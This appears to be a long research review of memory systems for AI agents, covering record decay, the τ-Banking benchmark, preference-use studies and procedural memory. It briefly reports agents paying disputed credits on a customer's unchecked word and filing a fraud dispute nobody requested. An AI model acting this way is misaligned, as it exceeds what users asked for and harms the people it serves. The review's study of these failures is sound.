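The store needs maintenance as it grows. Microsoft Research's *From raw interaction to reusable knowledge* warns that accumulated logs make searches slower and less reliable. It proposes PlugMem, which condenses logs into separate facts and skills. Microsoft reports that PlugMem beat other designs on three benchmarks while using less of the context window, though it was testing its own system. Condensing can also lose facts the agent needs, as MERIT showed in IT operations, where the extraction model left some out.

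Ostico's rule is that an agent must check for duplicates before it stores anything, but this check relies on the same kind of search that performed poorly on short names in Murshed's test. An agent that fails to find the old address will add the new one beside it. Ostico also recommends labelling each record with its project, which keeps one project's test command out of another project's results.

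Where nobody removes old records, a system can let them fade. Ostico gives Signet's default as a weight of 0.95 raised to the number of days since the agent stored the record. After 30 days, 0.95³⁰ leaves about 21% of the original weight. OpenClaw's dated notes fade more slowly:

| Age of record | Signet, unpinned | OpenClaw, dated notes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 70% | 85% |
| 30 days | 21% | 50% |
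| 90 days | 1% | 12.5% |

Decay is useful when an old and a new record compete, but a record's age is a poor guide to whether it is correct. A release procedure that a team uses once a quarter may still be correct when its record in Signet has dropped to 1% of its weight. A recently saved address that changed yesterday is wrong but still has nearly full weight. Decay also doesn't filter out a stale record that has no competitor. OpenClaw decides which notes are relevant enough to return before it applies the decay, so the old note still comes back.

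Signet lets the agent pin records that must not fade, and Ostico recommends this for test commands, deployment steps and firm constraints from the user. Pinned records also rank higher in searches. Pinning the PHPUnit command from the earlier example would keep it from fading in a project that rarely runs its tests. But if someone renames the group of external tests, the outdated command will keep its full weight and high rank until someone corrects it.

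An expiry date works better than decay when the end is known in advance, as with an instruction not to deploy until Friday. No one knows in advance when a fact like a customer's address will change, so the store has to be updated when it does. Jiang and colleagues point out that these updates can fall behind. Many systems process them in the background to avoid delaying the user, and if conversations arrive faster than the software can process them, the agent searches an outdated store.

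## Whether agents act on what they retrieve

MERIT's ignore rate showed that an agent may find the right record and still not act on it. τ-Banking is the most demanding test of this with written policies. It simulates a bank whose rules an agent can learn only by searching the bank's documents. The best agents now complete about half of its tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which reports independently run scores, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Each of the 97 tasks is worth about one percentage point, so the three are effectively tied.

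That is twice the best score of 25.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update from the company that built the benchmark, later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5. Some of the rise may come from better search tools, since the original test gave each agent one way of searching and Sierra's later runs let the model choose among three. Sierra also sells customer service agents, though agents score low on its benchmark. The detailed evidence on why agents fail still comes from the original study, and newer models now outscore all the ones it tested.

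### A bank whose rules are in its documents

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's knowledge base of 698 short documents, totaling about 195,000 tokens, on fees, interest rates, promotions and internal procedures. In each task, the agent talks to a customer, played by GPT-5.2, who may add requirements or change plans partway through. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. At the end, software compares the bank's database with the correct final state, so an agent that explains everything well but opens the wrong account fails.

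The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 are mentioned only in the documents, under names such as `freeze_debit_card_3892` that no agent could plausibly guess. To use one, the agent has to find its name, unlock it and then call it. This works much like a gate, because an agent that hasn't searched can't use these tools. But it guarantees only that the agent has seen the tool's name, which may be in a different document from the rule on when to use it. Without the documents, models passed 1% to 2% of attempts, and two of the 97 tasks check only that the agent doesn't invent an answer when there is none.

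Shi and colleagues ran every task four times with each model and search method. The methods were keyword search, two kinds of embedding search, and a terminal where the agent could run commands such as `grep` on the documents. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning did best, completing 25.52% of its attempts with the terminal. GPT-5.2 also had the highest share of tasks completed on all four attempts, with 13.40% (13 tasks) using embedding search, compared with 9.28% using the terminal.

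If every task were equally hard, an agent with a 25% success rate would complete all four attempts on fewer than 0.5% of tasks, far below the observed 9.28%. The agents must therefore have solved a small group of tasks quite dependably and seldom solved most of the others.

### The same tasks with the documents supplied

Shi and colleagues then removed the need to search by placing only the documents each task required in the agent's context window. Two reviewers had checked that these documents were enough to complete the task.

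| Model | Best result with search | Required documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.74% | 39.69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.62% | 36.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.42% | 33.76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.72% | 33.25% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.52% | 32.73% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 12.37% | 15.72% |

Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 75% of attempts when it had to search for the documents and about 60% when it already had them. Failure to find the right text therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of its failures, compared with about a tenth for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning.

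Even this improvement may be due partly to the absence of irrelevant text. In another test, Shi and colleagues loaded all 698 documents into the context window of the models that could hold them. No model passed more than 12% of its attempts, although the documents contained every rule it needed. GPT-5.2 passed less than half as often as it did when searching. Automatically loading an entire store this size would be a poor substitute for searching it.

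Agents that retrieved more of the required documents didn't always succeed more often. Using the same embedding search, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved 58% of the required documents and completed 20% of its attempts, while GPT-5.2 retrieved 45% and completed 25%.

The newest agents score above 39.69% even though they have to search, so that figure reflects the models of early 2026 rather than a limit of the tasks. Neither Sierra nor Artificial Analysis reports how the newer models score when they are given the documents, so there is no way to tell how many of their remaining failures are due to the search.

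### A lost wallet

An agent can also follow an accurate record and still do the wrong thing. Shi and colleagues introduce the benchmark with the case of a customer who has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card. The bank has a procedure for freezing cards, and a search for the customer's words would probably find it. But the rules for this card, combined with the customer's transaction history, require the agent to cancel it instead.

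To complete the task, the agent has to keep searching after it finds a procedure that matches the request. It needs to find the rule for this type of card, then the customer's transactions, and recognize that together they rule out a freeze. An agent that froze the card would fail the task without improvising, because it would have searched, found a correct record and followed it.

Shi and colleagues also publish a transcript of a longer lost-wallet task, in which a freeze comes first and a cancellation later. The customer thinks two debit cards are missing. GPT-5.2 searches for the procedures for freezing and closing a card, recommends a freeze because the customer isn't sure the wallet is gone, and freezes both cards. It then sees a credit card on the customer's file and asks whether it was in the wallet too. It was, so the agent orders a replacement.

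Later the customer gives up looking and asks to cancel both debit cards. The agent searches again for the rules that apply to each account. One account is in the bank's lowest tier, and its holder must wait 48 hours after closing a card before ordering another. The agent unfreezes both cards, closes them and orders a replacement only for the other account.

A single search at the start would probably have missed the 48-hour rule, because the agent had no reason to look for it until the customer asked to cancel. Sierra reports that the strongest agents search again whenever the conversation brings up something new, while the weakest search once and work from whatever comes back. Sierra gives no counts, but the difference matters for rules such as Anthropic's, which an agent could satisfy by looking once at the start.

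### Guesses inside the search

Shi and colleagues had language models explain each failed attempt and group the explanations. They describe four common kinds of error:

| Error | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient search and unsupported assumptions | About 23% | A customer asks which account pays the highest referral bonus, and the agent considers only credit cards |
| Misjudging how products interact | About 14.5% | The agent recommends a credit card that raises the interest on a savings account, although another savings account pays more without it |
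| Doing things in the wrong order | About 5% | The agent files a dispute first, which blocks the credit limit increase the customer also wanted |
| Trusting the customer's claims | About 4% | A customer says the bank has approved some disputes, and the agent pays the credits without checking |

These add up to less than half of the failures, and Shi and colleagues don't classify the rest. The shares also cover every setup, including those where the agent had to search, so they don't show why Claude Opus 4.5 failed 60% of its attempts when it was given the documents.

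In the referral example, the customer hadn't mentioned credit cards. The bank's documents also describe the referral bonuses it pays on other kinds of account. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several.

This is improvisation, even though the agent searches. It assumed, without evidence from any record, that "account" meant a credit card, and that assumption determined which documents it found. The guess is hard to detect because the documents are genuine and the agent may quote them accurately. Requiring a search would not catch it, nor would checking that every fact in the answer appears in a retrieved document. The agent could have avoided the error by asking the customer which accounts to compare, or by searching for referral bonuses in general before narrowing the query.

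This kind of searching can also be slow. With the terminal, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same success rate, but GPT-5.2 ran about 2.3 times as many commands and took 26 minutes per task, compared with 3 for Claude Opus 4.5. Shi and colleagues name assumptions as one common cause. Some models commit to an early guess, and others switch between unfocused searches. Part of the difference in time reflects how fast each company serves its model.

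Better agents seem to search less. According to Sierra, GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, and its success rate was 12 points higher. Its queries were also more specific. For one frustrated customer with a medical emergency, it searched for the bank's codes for transferring such a case to a person. Sierra also describes agents that take the correct actions and then one nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card.

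### Remembering an allergy without using it

The bank tests long procedures, so a failure can have many causes. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) studied a much simpler case, in which an agent has to apply a single remembered fact about its user. They tested 1,000 such facts twice each, with 20 facts for each of 50 fictional people. They call all of these facts preferences. Most are tastes and interests, but 162 concern health and 100 concern emotional difficulties.

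For a pollen allergy, the recall question is "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The action test might be a request for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. The request doesn't mention the allergy, but a good answer would take it into account. The two tests run in separate sessions, so the recall question can't remind the agent of the fact. GPT-5 grades both. For the action test, it compares the agent's answer with one from the same model without memory. The agent passes if only its answer shows awareness of the fact.

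Each fact also appears in the conversation history in one of three ways. The user may state it outright ("every spring I get hay fever"). It may come up in passing, as when the user asks for help with an email that mentions sneezing and suggests meeting in a tea house instead of the park. Or the agent may have to infer it from a conversation about watery eyes on windy days and non-drowsy tablets.

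Feng and colleagues report a utilization rate:

utilization = facts the agent both recalled and acted on / facts the agent recalled

The study tested 16 systems. Four were models that received each person's whole history, about 30,000 tokens. The other 12 used various kinds of memory, all with GPT-4o-mini. The figures given here are averages over the three ways of expressing a fact, and some of the ranges are calculated from the study's results for each type of preference.

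| Memory type | System | Recalled | Acted on, of those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 16% |
| | GPT-4o | 66% | 32% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 79% | 57% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 65% |
| Keyword search | BM25 | 39% | 17% |
| Embedding search | Three embedding models | 52–57% | 32–34% |
| Structured store | Mem0 | 60% | 55% |
| | Zep, Cognee, HippoRAG-v2 | 19–47% | 17–28% |
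| Memory the agent manages | Letta, Self-RAG, MemoryOS, A-MEM | 42–58% | 23–35% |

The results are clearest when the model had the whole history, because the fact was in the context window during both tests, so no search could have missed it. When users had stated a fact outright, GPT-4o-mini recalled 84% of the facts but acted on only a fifth of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99% and acted on about 82%. Its average of 65% is lower because it acted less often on facts that users had mentioned in passing or left it to infer.

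Mem0 more than tripled GPT-4o-mini's utilization rate. It uses a model to extract short facts from each conversation and later retrieves those that seem relevant, so the agent reads a few plain statements instead of 30,000 tokens of conversation. But the other structured stores did much worse with the same model, so structure alone doesn't explain Mem0's result.

For systems that search, a low utilization rate can also reflect failed searches, whereas MERIT's ignore rate does not. For example, a system may retrieve a user's allergy when asked directly about allergies but not when asked to plan a picnic, and that miss still lowers its utilization rate.

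Some misses are also harmless. In one test case, the user enjoys quiet mornings with tea and asks for a small gift to make the mornings nicer. A suggestion unrelated to tea would fail the test but could still be a good gift. Ignoring an allergy is more serious. Feng and colleagues write that utilization was lowest for health facts across all systems, but their detailed results show otherwise for the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 71% of the health facts it recalled, compared with 57% of neutral tastes. Utilization was lowest for health facts in most systems built on GPT-4o-mini. With the whole history in context, that model acted on just 5% of the health facts it recalled.

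### Why a retrieved record goes unused

One explanation is that the agent doesn't recognize the record as relevant. A request for a picnic plan doesn't mention allergies, so the agent has to make the connection itself. Feng and colleagues tested part of this on the 722 cases in which the agent with Mem0 had recalled a fact but not acted on it. They first added the original conversation about the fact to the agent's context. If the agent still failed, they gave it the fact in one plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy".

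| What made the agent act on the fact | All cases | Facts the user had stated outright |
|---|---|---|
| The original conversation | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| One plain sentence | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Neither | 16.2% | 16.5% |

Feng and colleagues call these failures of retrieval, comprehension and application. Over half of the time, the agent failed when given the conversation but succeeded when given the same information in a sentence. This favors writing records as short statements over saving transcripts. It also fits OpenClaw's advice that a note should include the condition under which it applies, although Feng and colleagues did not test such notes.

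The experiment can't fully separate understanding a fact from noticing that it matters. Giving the agent a single sentence about an allergy with a request for a picnic plan strongly suggests that the allergy is relevant. An agent with 50 such sentences in its memory wouldn't get that hint. The experiment also used only GPT-4o-mini, which is much weaker than current models.

Another explanation is that the agent has to combine several simple rules and work out how each step affects the next. In one of the bank's tasks, a customer wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. The bank won't open a business account for anyone who has a closed account. To open a savings account, a customer must also have held another account for at least 14 days, and closing the old checking account would leave this customer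 with only a 12-day-old account. The agent therefore has to open both new accounts before it closes anything. Agents have trouble with long procedures even when a single document sets out the order. In Skilder's refund scenarios, they always retrieved the policy but often left out steps.

The best evidence for this explanation is the comparison between GPT-5.2's two reasoning settings. Given the required documents, the model completed 15.72% of its attempts without reasoning and 32.73% with high reasoning. The documents were the same, so the difference came from how the model worked with them. More reasoning may also have helped in other ways, such as by preventing mistakes in tool calls. Shi and colleagues did not run the more direct test of varying only the number of rules.

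The record may also conflict with what the user asks for, as in the lost-wallet case and the case of the customer who claims that the bank has approved a dispute. Neither study tested the effect of such a conflict on its own. A researcher could test it by giving agents the same policy and the same lost card, and having one customer ask to cancel the card and another ask to freeze it. If agents did better with the customer who asked to cancel, the conflict would explain the difference.

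A record can also contradict what the model learned in training. To test this, Feng and colleagues compared tastes that fit a stereotype of the person's background with tastes that go against it. When GPT-4o-mini had the whole history, it acted on 20% of the stereotypical tastes it recalled and 11% of the others. With Mem0, the rates were 55% and 64%. They conclude that the model relied on its expectations about such people when it had the whole history, and that retrieved memories overrode those expectations in Mem0 and the other systems.

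The evidence for GPT-4o-mini is weaker than those averages suggest. When users had stated their tastes outright, it acted on 23% of the tastes that went against the stereotype and 20% of those that fit it. The gap in the average comes entirely from the less direct conversations, where the model recalled so few unexpected tastes that it had only about 19 chances to act on one, and it did so once. The grading could partly explain Mem0's higher rate for unexpected tastes, since an answer shaped by an unusual taste is easier to tell apart from an answer without memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no difference, at 66% and 67%.

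## How stored procedures change an agent's actions

An agent that acts on a stored procedure should improvise less, but most studies of procedural memory measure only whether the agent succeeds more often. *COGENT* (2026), which describes software that simulates people using a computer, includes a small demonstration in which an agent with an empty memory closed a window by clicking the on-screen close button. With a stored procedure for the keyboard shortcut Alt+F4, the agent used the shortcut instead. The window closed both times, so a success rate would not show that the procedure had changed the action.

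### Four measures of improvisation

An agent's logs offer four ways to look for improvisation.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Whether the agent finished sooner | Whether it dropped wasted steps or useful checks |
| Exploratory actions | How much the agent tried out before it found a way that worked | Whether the exploring was necessary |
| Variation between repeated runs | Whether the agent has settled on one way of working | Whether that way comes from the record |
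| Agreement with the stored procedure | Whether the action matches the record | Whether the agent would have done the same without it |

A second demonstration in *COGENT* shows a drop in exploratory actions. The agent had to open the file manager from a row of icons. Without memory, it chose the wrong icon five times before finding the right one. With nine stored items about the icons and how to open them, it chose correctly the first time. Exploratory actions are easy to count in this task because only one icon was right, but they are harder to count in a coding task, where reading a configuration file might be exploration or a sensible check.

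*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) defines four scores for how closely repeated runs agree. Suppose an agent fixes the same PHP bug twice. In the first run it reads a file, runs the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again. In the second it skips the first test run.

| What the score compares | Agreement between the two runs |
|---|---|
| The first action | 1 |
| The set of action types | 1 |
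| How often each type occurs | 0.98 |
| The order of the actions | 0.75 |

The last score is based on the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here, one of the four actions must be deleted, so the agreement is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

These scores compare only types of action, so none of them would show whether the agent ran PHPUnit with the stored options. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates an agent's choice of tools from the values it passes to them, and predicts that agents will be much more consistent in their choice of tools. A stored command matters mainly for the values. *GraphACM* (2026) compares only actions that agents take from equivalent states, which shows where the runs diverge.

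A stored procedure has plenty of variation to reduce. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), four reasoning-agent setups were inconsistent on 38% to 74% of repeated tasks. But an agent can also improvise consistently. One that runs plain `vendor/bin/phpunit` every time, without looking for the stored command, would get a perfect consistency score.

### How Memp turns a past run into a procedure

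Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Memp*, describe the full process of storing and reusing a procedure:

1. The agent completes a task. The software keeps the trajectory τ, which is the sequence of actions and results, and a reward r between 0 and 1 for how well the task went.
2. A builder B turns these into a procedure, m = B(τ, r). It can keep the trajectory word for word, have a model summarize it as a general script, or store both.
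3. The software indexes the procedure by a vector that represents the original task.
4. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves the procedure whose original task has the highest cosine similarity to it.
5. The software adds the procedure to the context window before the agent begins.
6. After a batch of tasks, the software updates the store. It can add every new procedure, add only those from successful runs, or revise a procedure that led to a failure.

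In one example, the agent has to heat an egg in a simulated house. A procedure from a similar task gives the egg's approximate location and the heating steps in order, so the agent doesn't have to search the whole kitchen.

Fang and colleagues found that revising failed procedures worked best of the three ways to update the store. For their main tests, though, they built the memory from correct trajectories supplied with the benchmarks, and most real agents don't have such trajectories.

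Memp also chooses a procedure by similarity alone. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the conditions under which a skill applies as part of the skill. Memp's procedures don't state those conditions separately, so the agent itself has to notice when an old procedure doesn't fit.

### Household tasks and travel planning

Fang and colleagues tested Memp on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on TravelPlanner, which scores an agent's trip plans on common sense and on hard constraints, such as the traveler's budget. The figures compare an agent with no memory to one using the version of Memp that stores both trajectories and scripts.

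| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks completed | 42% → 78% | 35% → 75% | 41% → 77% |
| Household steps | 23.8 → 15.0 | 24.1 → 15.8 | 21.4 → 15.3 |
| Travel, common sense | 71.9 → 79.9 | 63.5 → 65.5 | 56.6 → 63.8 |
| Travel, hard constraints | 12.9 → 9.8 | 33.1 → 30.1 | 7.3 → 14.2 |
| Travel steps | 17.8 → 14.6 | 18.8 → 15.3 | 18.3 → 17.9 |

The household gains are large, but all three models are now old. The only token figure comes from a single example, in which memory saved 9 steps and 685 tokens, and one example is too few to estimate an average saving.

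In Fang and colleagues' travel results, GPT-4o and Claude met fewer hard constraints with every form of memory than with none. GPT-4o's score fell from 12.9 to 5.5 when it received only scripts, and Claude took slightly more steps with scripts than with no memory. These results contradict the paper's claim that every form of memory raised scores on both benchmarks and reduced steps.

The agents may have followed the pattern of an earlier trip and paid less attention to what the new traveler wanted. In that case, some of the steps they skipped were checks they should have made. Fang and colleagues did not count checks separately, so this is a guess.

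The agents also received randomly chosen trips in place of similar ones. GPT-4o's steps still fell from 17.8 to 15.1, about 85% of the reduction it got from the best search method, so most of the reduction didn't depend on finding the record that best fitted the task. A random trip can still show the general order of work, such as looking up flights before hotels.

### Why average steps can mislead

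A failing agent often keeps trying until it reaches the step limit. If memory turns some failures into successes, the average number of steps will fall even if no successful run gets shorter. As a made-up example, suppose successful runs take 15 steps and failed runs take 30. At a 40% success rate, the average is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 30 = 24 steps. At 80%, it is 18. A result like Memp's on household tasks could likewise come partly from the higher success rate.

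*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports successful and failed runs separately. Its memory stores short strategies drawn from both kinds of run. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, memory shortened successful runs on the shopping site from 6.8 steps to 4.7, and failed runs from 8.7 to 7.3. On the other three sites, successful runs became 1.0 to 1.4 steps shorter. However, the successful runs with and without memory cover different tasks, because the agent with memory also succeeded on some tasks that it would otherwise have failed.

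Ouyang and colleagues conclude that memory reduced unnecessary exploration. That is plausible, but a step count does not distinguish aimless clicks from useful checks.

### Results for two other memory systems

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to extract routines that recur across tasks and replace their details with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". Workflows can build on each other. After learning to find a place by name on a map, the agent used those steps in a longer workflow for finding the place's zip code.

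The table gives the original results for both systems. SWE-Bench Verified is a set of real software bugs.

| System and model | Benchmark | Success, without → with memory | Steps, without → with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory, GPT-4 | WebArena | 15.0% → 35.5% | 7.9 → 5.9 |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena | 40.5% → 48.8% | 9.7 → 8.3 |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena | 46.7% → 53.9% | 8.8 → 7.4 |
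| ReasoningBank, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 41.7% → 46.3% | 8.0 → 7.3 |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash | SWE-Bench Verified | 34.2% → 38.8% | 30.3 → 27.5 |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-Bench Verified | 54.0% → 57.4% | 21.1 → 19.8 |

Wang and colleagues also compare their system with a stronger agent, which saw more of each page's code and had a 23.5% success rate. They give no step count for that agent, so the two-step saving is only relative to the weaker one.

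Many WebArena tasks share a template, so a workflow from one task can nearly solve another. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) warns against testing procedures on near-duplicates, because a procedure may preserve a shortcut that works only on those tasks. Wang and colleagues checked for this by using one task from each template, and the success rate still rose from 20.5% to 33.2%.

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) later found weaknesses in the workflows themselves. About half the time Agent Workflow Memory created a shopping workflow, it did so after a failed run that a model had judged successful. Many other workflows were too generic to help. One gave steps for finding a price range by sorting the products and going to the last page, but none for checking whether sorting was available. Later comparisons also found cases where this kind of memory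 made agents perform worse.

### Results with newer models

*Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) tested procedural memory on five models, running each task five times. Average steps fell from 25.2 to 20.2. For GPT-5 they fell from 24.2 to 20.7, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 25.2 to 21.0. Reliability, the average success rate on tasks that the agent completed at least once, rose from 74.5% to 79.0%. This measures how consistent the results were, but two successful runs could have followed entirely different steps.

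The effect on steps also depends on the task. *CONTRAMEM* (2026), which tested models including DeepSeek V4 Pro, counted the events in each run:

| Type of task | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 55.6 | 40.2 |
| Timing | 70.9 | 61.0 |
| Ambiguous requests | 29.5 | 24.3 |
| Carrying out instructions | 30.3 | 31.1 |
| Adapting to changes | 19.0 | 20.7 |

Memory reduced the number of events most when the agent had the most searching to do, which fits the idea that it reduces exploration. On tasks that required adapting to changes, the number of events rose slightly. That could be a good sign if the agent was checking whether the old procedure still applied, but the counts don't show what the extra events were.

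### Why skills help, and what the evidence can show

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared what agents did with different kinds of memory, as well as how often they succeeded. They used the same successful and failed runs of each task to produce both a cleaned-up record, called workflow memory, and a skill. Agents then attempted the task with the skill, with the workflow memory or with neither. The two main setups were Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

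Across 528 three-way comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with a skill, 55.9% with workflow memory and 59.1% with neither. The success rate with a skill was 6.1 points higher than with workflow memory (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4), but only 2.8 points higher than with neither, and that interval (−2.3 to 8.0) includes zero. Both intervals may be too narrow, because the 528 comparisons appear to use 88 tasks six times each.

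A language model then judged why each run turned out as it did. It attributed 65.7% of the skill cases to "procedural anchoring", meaning that the skill gave the agent a usable order of work, a checklist or a way to verify the result. It attributed only 4.5% to the skill mainly supplying missing knowledge.

In one example of anchoring, the agent had to speed up a web shop's checkout, which requests a customer's account, the shop's settings and the customer's profile. The profile request needs the account but not the settings. The agent with workflow memory waited for both before requesting the profile, and the checkout took 915 milliseconds, over the limit of 800. The skill included advice to start a dependent request as soon as the information it needs arrives. The agent with the skill did that and cut the time to about 712 milliseconds.

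The 65.7% figure probably overstates how often a skill changed what the agent did. In runs with a skill, the judge attributed success to the skill in 61.6% and to the agent alone in only 0.2%. Yet agents with no memory succeeded 59.1% of the time, so many of the successes credited to a skill would probably have happened anyway. The judge also labelled 10.4% of the runs without memory as successes guided by a skill, so either it made mistakes or some tasks came with their own skills. A person checked the labels that Jiang and colleagues used to develop their categories, but not all 528 comparisons.

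Jiang and colleagues divide the effects of skills into several stages:

- **Representation.** Workflow memory kept failed attempts and long explorations. Agents ran out of time in 10.6% of runs with it, compared with 4.4% with a skill and 1.7% with neither. On 83 tasks with complete token records, agents used an average of 556,000 tokens without memory, 426,000 with workflow memory and 522,000 with a skill.
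- **Abstraction.** The model that writes a skill has to separate good steps from bad ones. In one test with three successful and two failed runs per task, agents succeeded 75% of the time when the skill's writer knew which runs had succeeded, and 40% when it didn't. Skills made only from failures did worse than no memory in all six combinations of agent and benchmark.
- **Retrieval.** When the library grew from 5 to 100 skills, the share of skills the agents used that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Success barely changed, going from 36.4% to 39.3%. With 100 skills, Gemini's share was 0.7%, about what it would score if it usually opened everything.
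- **Invocation.** In 10.0% of runs with a skill, the agent ignored the guidance or applied it badly.
- **Transfer.** The study also gave memories built from Codex runs to Gemini CLI, but judged them by success alone, so this test doesn't show whether Gemini followed the same procedure.

The study's main limitation for a memory-first protocol is that the agents repeated the tasks the skills came from. The checkout skill may have described something close to the answer. The study therefore shows more about how to record a known task than about whether a procedure helps with a new one.

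### The missing experiment

Nearly all of these studies compare agents that have memory with agents that don't. A memory-first protocol instead changes whether an agent must search the memory it already has. No published experiment appears to vary that rule alone and measure improvisation on a useful scale. Vercel's test varied the instruction but measured skill use and pass rates rather than improvisation. Codeminer42 checked whether agents followed a stored way of working, but on only four turns.

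Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Only When Needed*, come close in the way they train an agent. When the agent decides to search its memory, the software replays the same earlier steps and continues from there both with and without the search. It scores the difference as

Δ = (R_search − R_none) + λ × (T_none − T_search) / T_none

Here R is the task reward, T is the number of steps and λ is the weight given to speed. If both runs earn the same reward but the search cuts the steps from 20 to 12, then Δ is 0.4λ and training rewards the search, even if the eight missing steps were useful checks. The trained agent completed 73.5% of tasks on a science benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the best alternative, and used about a third fewer rounds. But the method tests only searches the agent chose to make, so it can't show what happens when a rule forces the agent to search when it otherwise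 wouldn't.

Two other studies vary how memory reaches the agent. *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (2026) found that a trained agent scored 62.7 on memory tests when it could search its memory itself and 54.1 when it received results passively. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) found that selective reminders worked better than showing the agent its whole memory at every step. Neither study isolates the effect of requiring the agent to search its memory first.

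The missing experiment would change only what the agent must do before it acts. One group of agents could search memory when they liked, a second would have a written rule to search it before certain actions, and a third would have a gate that enforced that rule. A fourth group would have to read the project's configuration file first, to test whether any benefit came from memory or from pausing to look at something.

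The stored procedures should involve choices that don't affect success. In a PHP project, for example, `composer test` and `vendor/bin/phpunit --no-coverage` might both work. Half of the runs would have a record specifying the first command, and the other half a record specifying the second. If agents use `composer test` 80% of the time when the record specifies it and 30% of the time when the record specifies the other command, the record accounts for a difference of 50 percentage points. The remaining 30% would have matched by chance or habit. Some tasks should have no record, to show whether agents guess or investigate after an empty search.

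Researchers would count searches, exploratory actions and checks separately. They would also leave the required search out of the step count, because including it would make agents following the rule seem less efficient even if nothing else changed. *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a study of a simulated robot, is a good model for the comparison. It set out its plan in advance and gave each version of the agent the same 100 starting situations. Using the same situations made it possible to identify 29 that the robot handled successfully only when it could retrieve earlier experience.

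The experiment would need to be larger than most tests of instructions so far. Researchers would need about 150 independent runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of agents using the recorded command. Repeating a few tasks many times would not be enough, because runs of the same task tend to resemble each other.

It would be most useful to compare the 50-point difference in the example with the difference when agents are required to search. If the rule made more agents search but the difference stayed at 50 points, the extra searches would not have reduced improvisation.

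## When following memory is worse than improvising

An agent that follows a stored procedure can fail a task it would have completed by improvising. An average success rate hides these failures because tasks the agent completes only with memory offset them. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) count the two groups of tasks separately and look for the stored record that led to each failure.

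### Gain and regression

Lee and colleagues run an agent on each task three times without memory and take the majority outcome as the reference. B is 1 if the agent succeeded at least twice, and 0 otherwise. M is the outcome of one run with memory, again 1 for success and 0 for failure. The two measures are

Gain = Pr(M = 1 | B = 0)

Regression = Pr(M = 0 | B = 1)

Gain is the share of runs with memory that succeed on tasks the agent usually fails without it. Regression is the share that fail on tasks the agent usually completes. If p is the proportion of tasks the agent usually completes, its success rate with memory is

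p × (1 − Regression) + (1 − p) × Gain

Suppose an agent usually completes 80 of 100 tasks. One memory fixes 5 of the 20 failures and breaks nothing, while another fixes 15 but breaks 10 tasks that used to work. Both bring the agent to 85%, but the first causes no regression and the second causes 12.5%, or 10 of the original 80 successes. The difference would matter to a shop whose agent already handles refunds well, since the second memory might break that.

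Regression also does more harm as agents improve. Each point of regression cancels four points of gain when p is 0.8 and nineteen when p is 0.95.

Some regression happens by chance. Lee and colleagues ran the agent three more times without memory, and it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it had usually completed. A 9.7% regression rate with memory therefore shows no harm on balance. A lower rate means that memory made the agent steadier overall, even if particular records still caused failures.

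### Eight sets of tasks

Lee and colleagues built WikiTrace, a memory that links each lesson to the run it came from. They tested it on 821 tasks in eight suites: household tasks in familiar and unfamiliar rooms, simulated science experiments, Minecraft crafting with familiar and new items, everyday jobs in familiar and new apps, and customer service for a shop. They ran the agent on DeepSeek V4 Flash, with three trials per suite for each kind of memory. They built every memory from the same training runs and kept it fixed during the test.

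The comparison included Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, both adapted to this procedure, and ExpeL, which keeps a list of rules and revises it after each successful run. Another group of agents received WikiTrace's lessons without the links. The task counts here are per-trial averages summed across the suites.

| Memory | Average score | Usual failures it fixed (of 172) | Usual successes it broke (of 649) |
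|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | – | – |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 | 61 | 53 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 | 66 | 53 |
| ExpeL | 80.3 | 62 | 64 |
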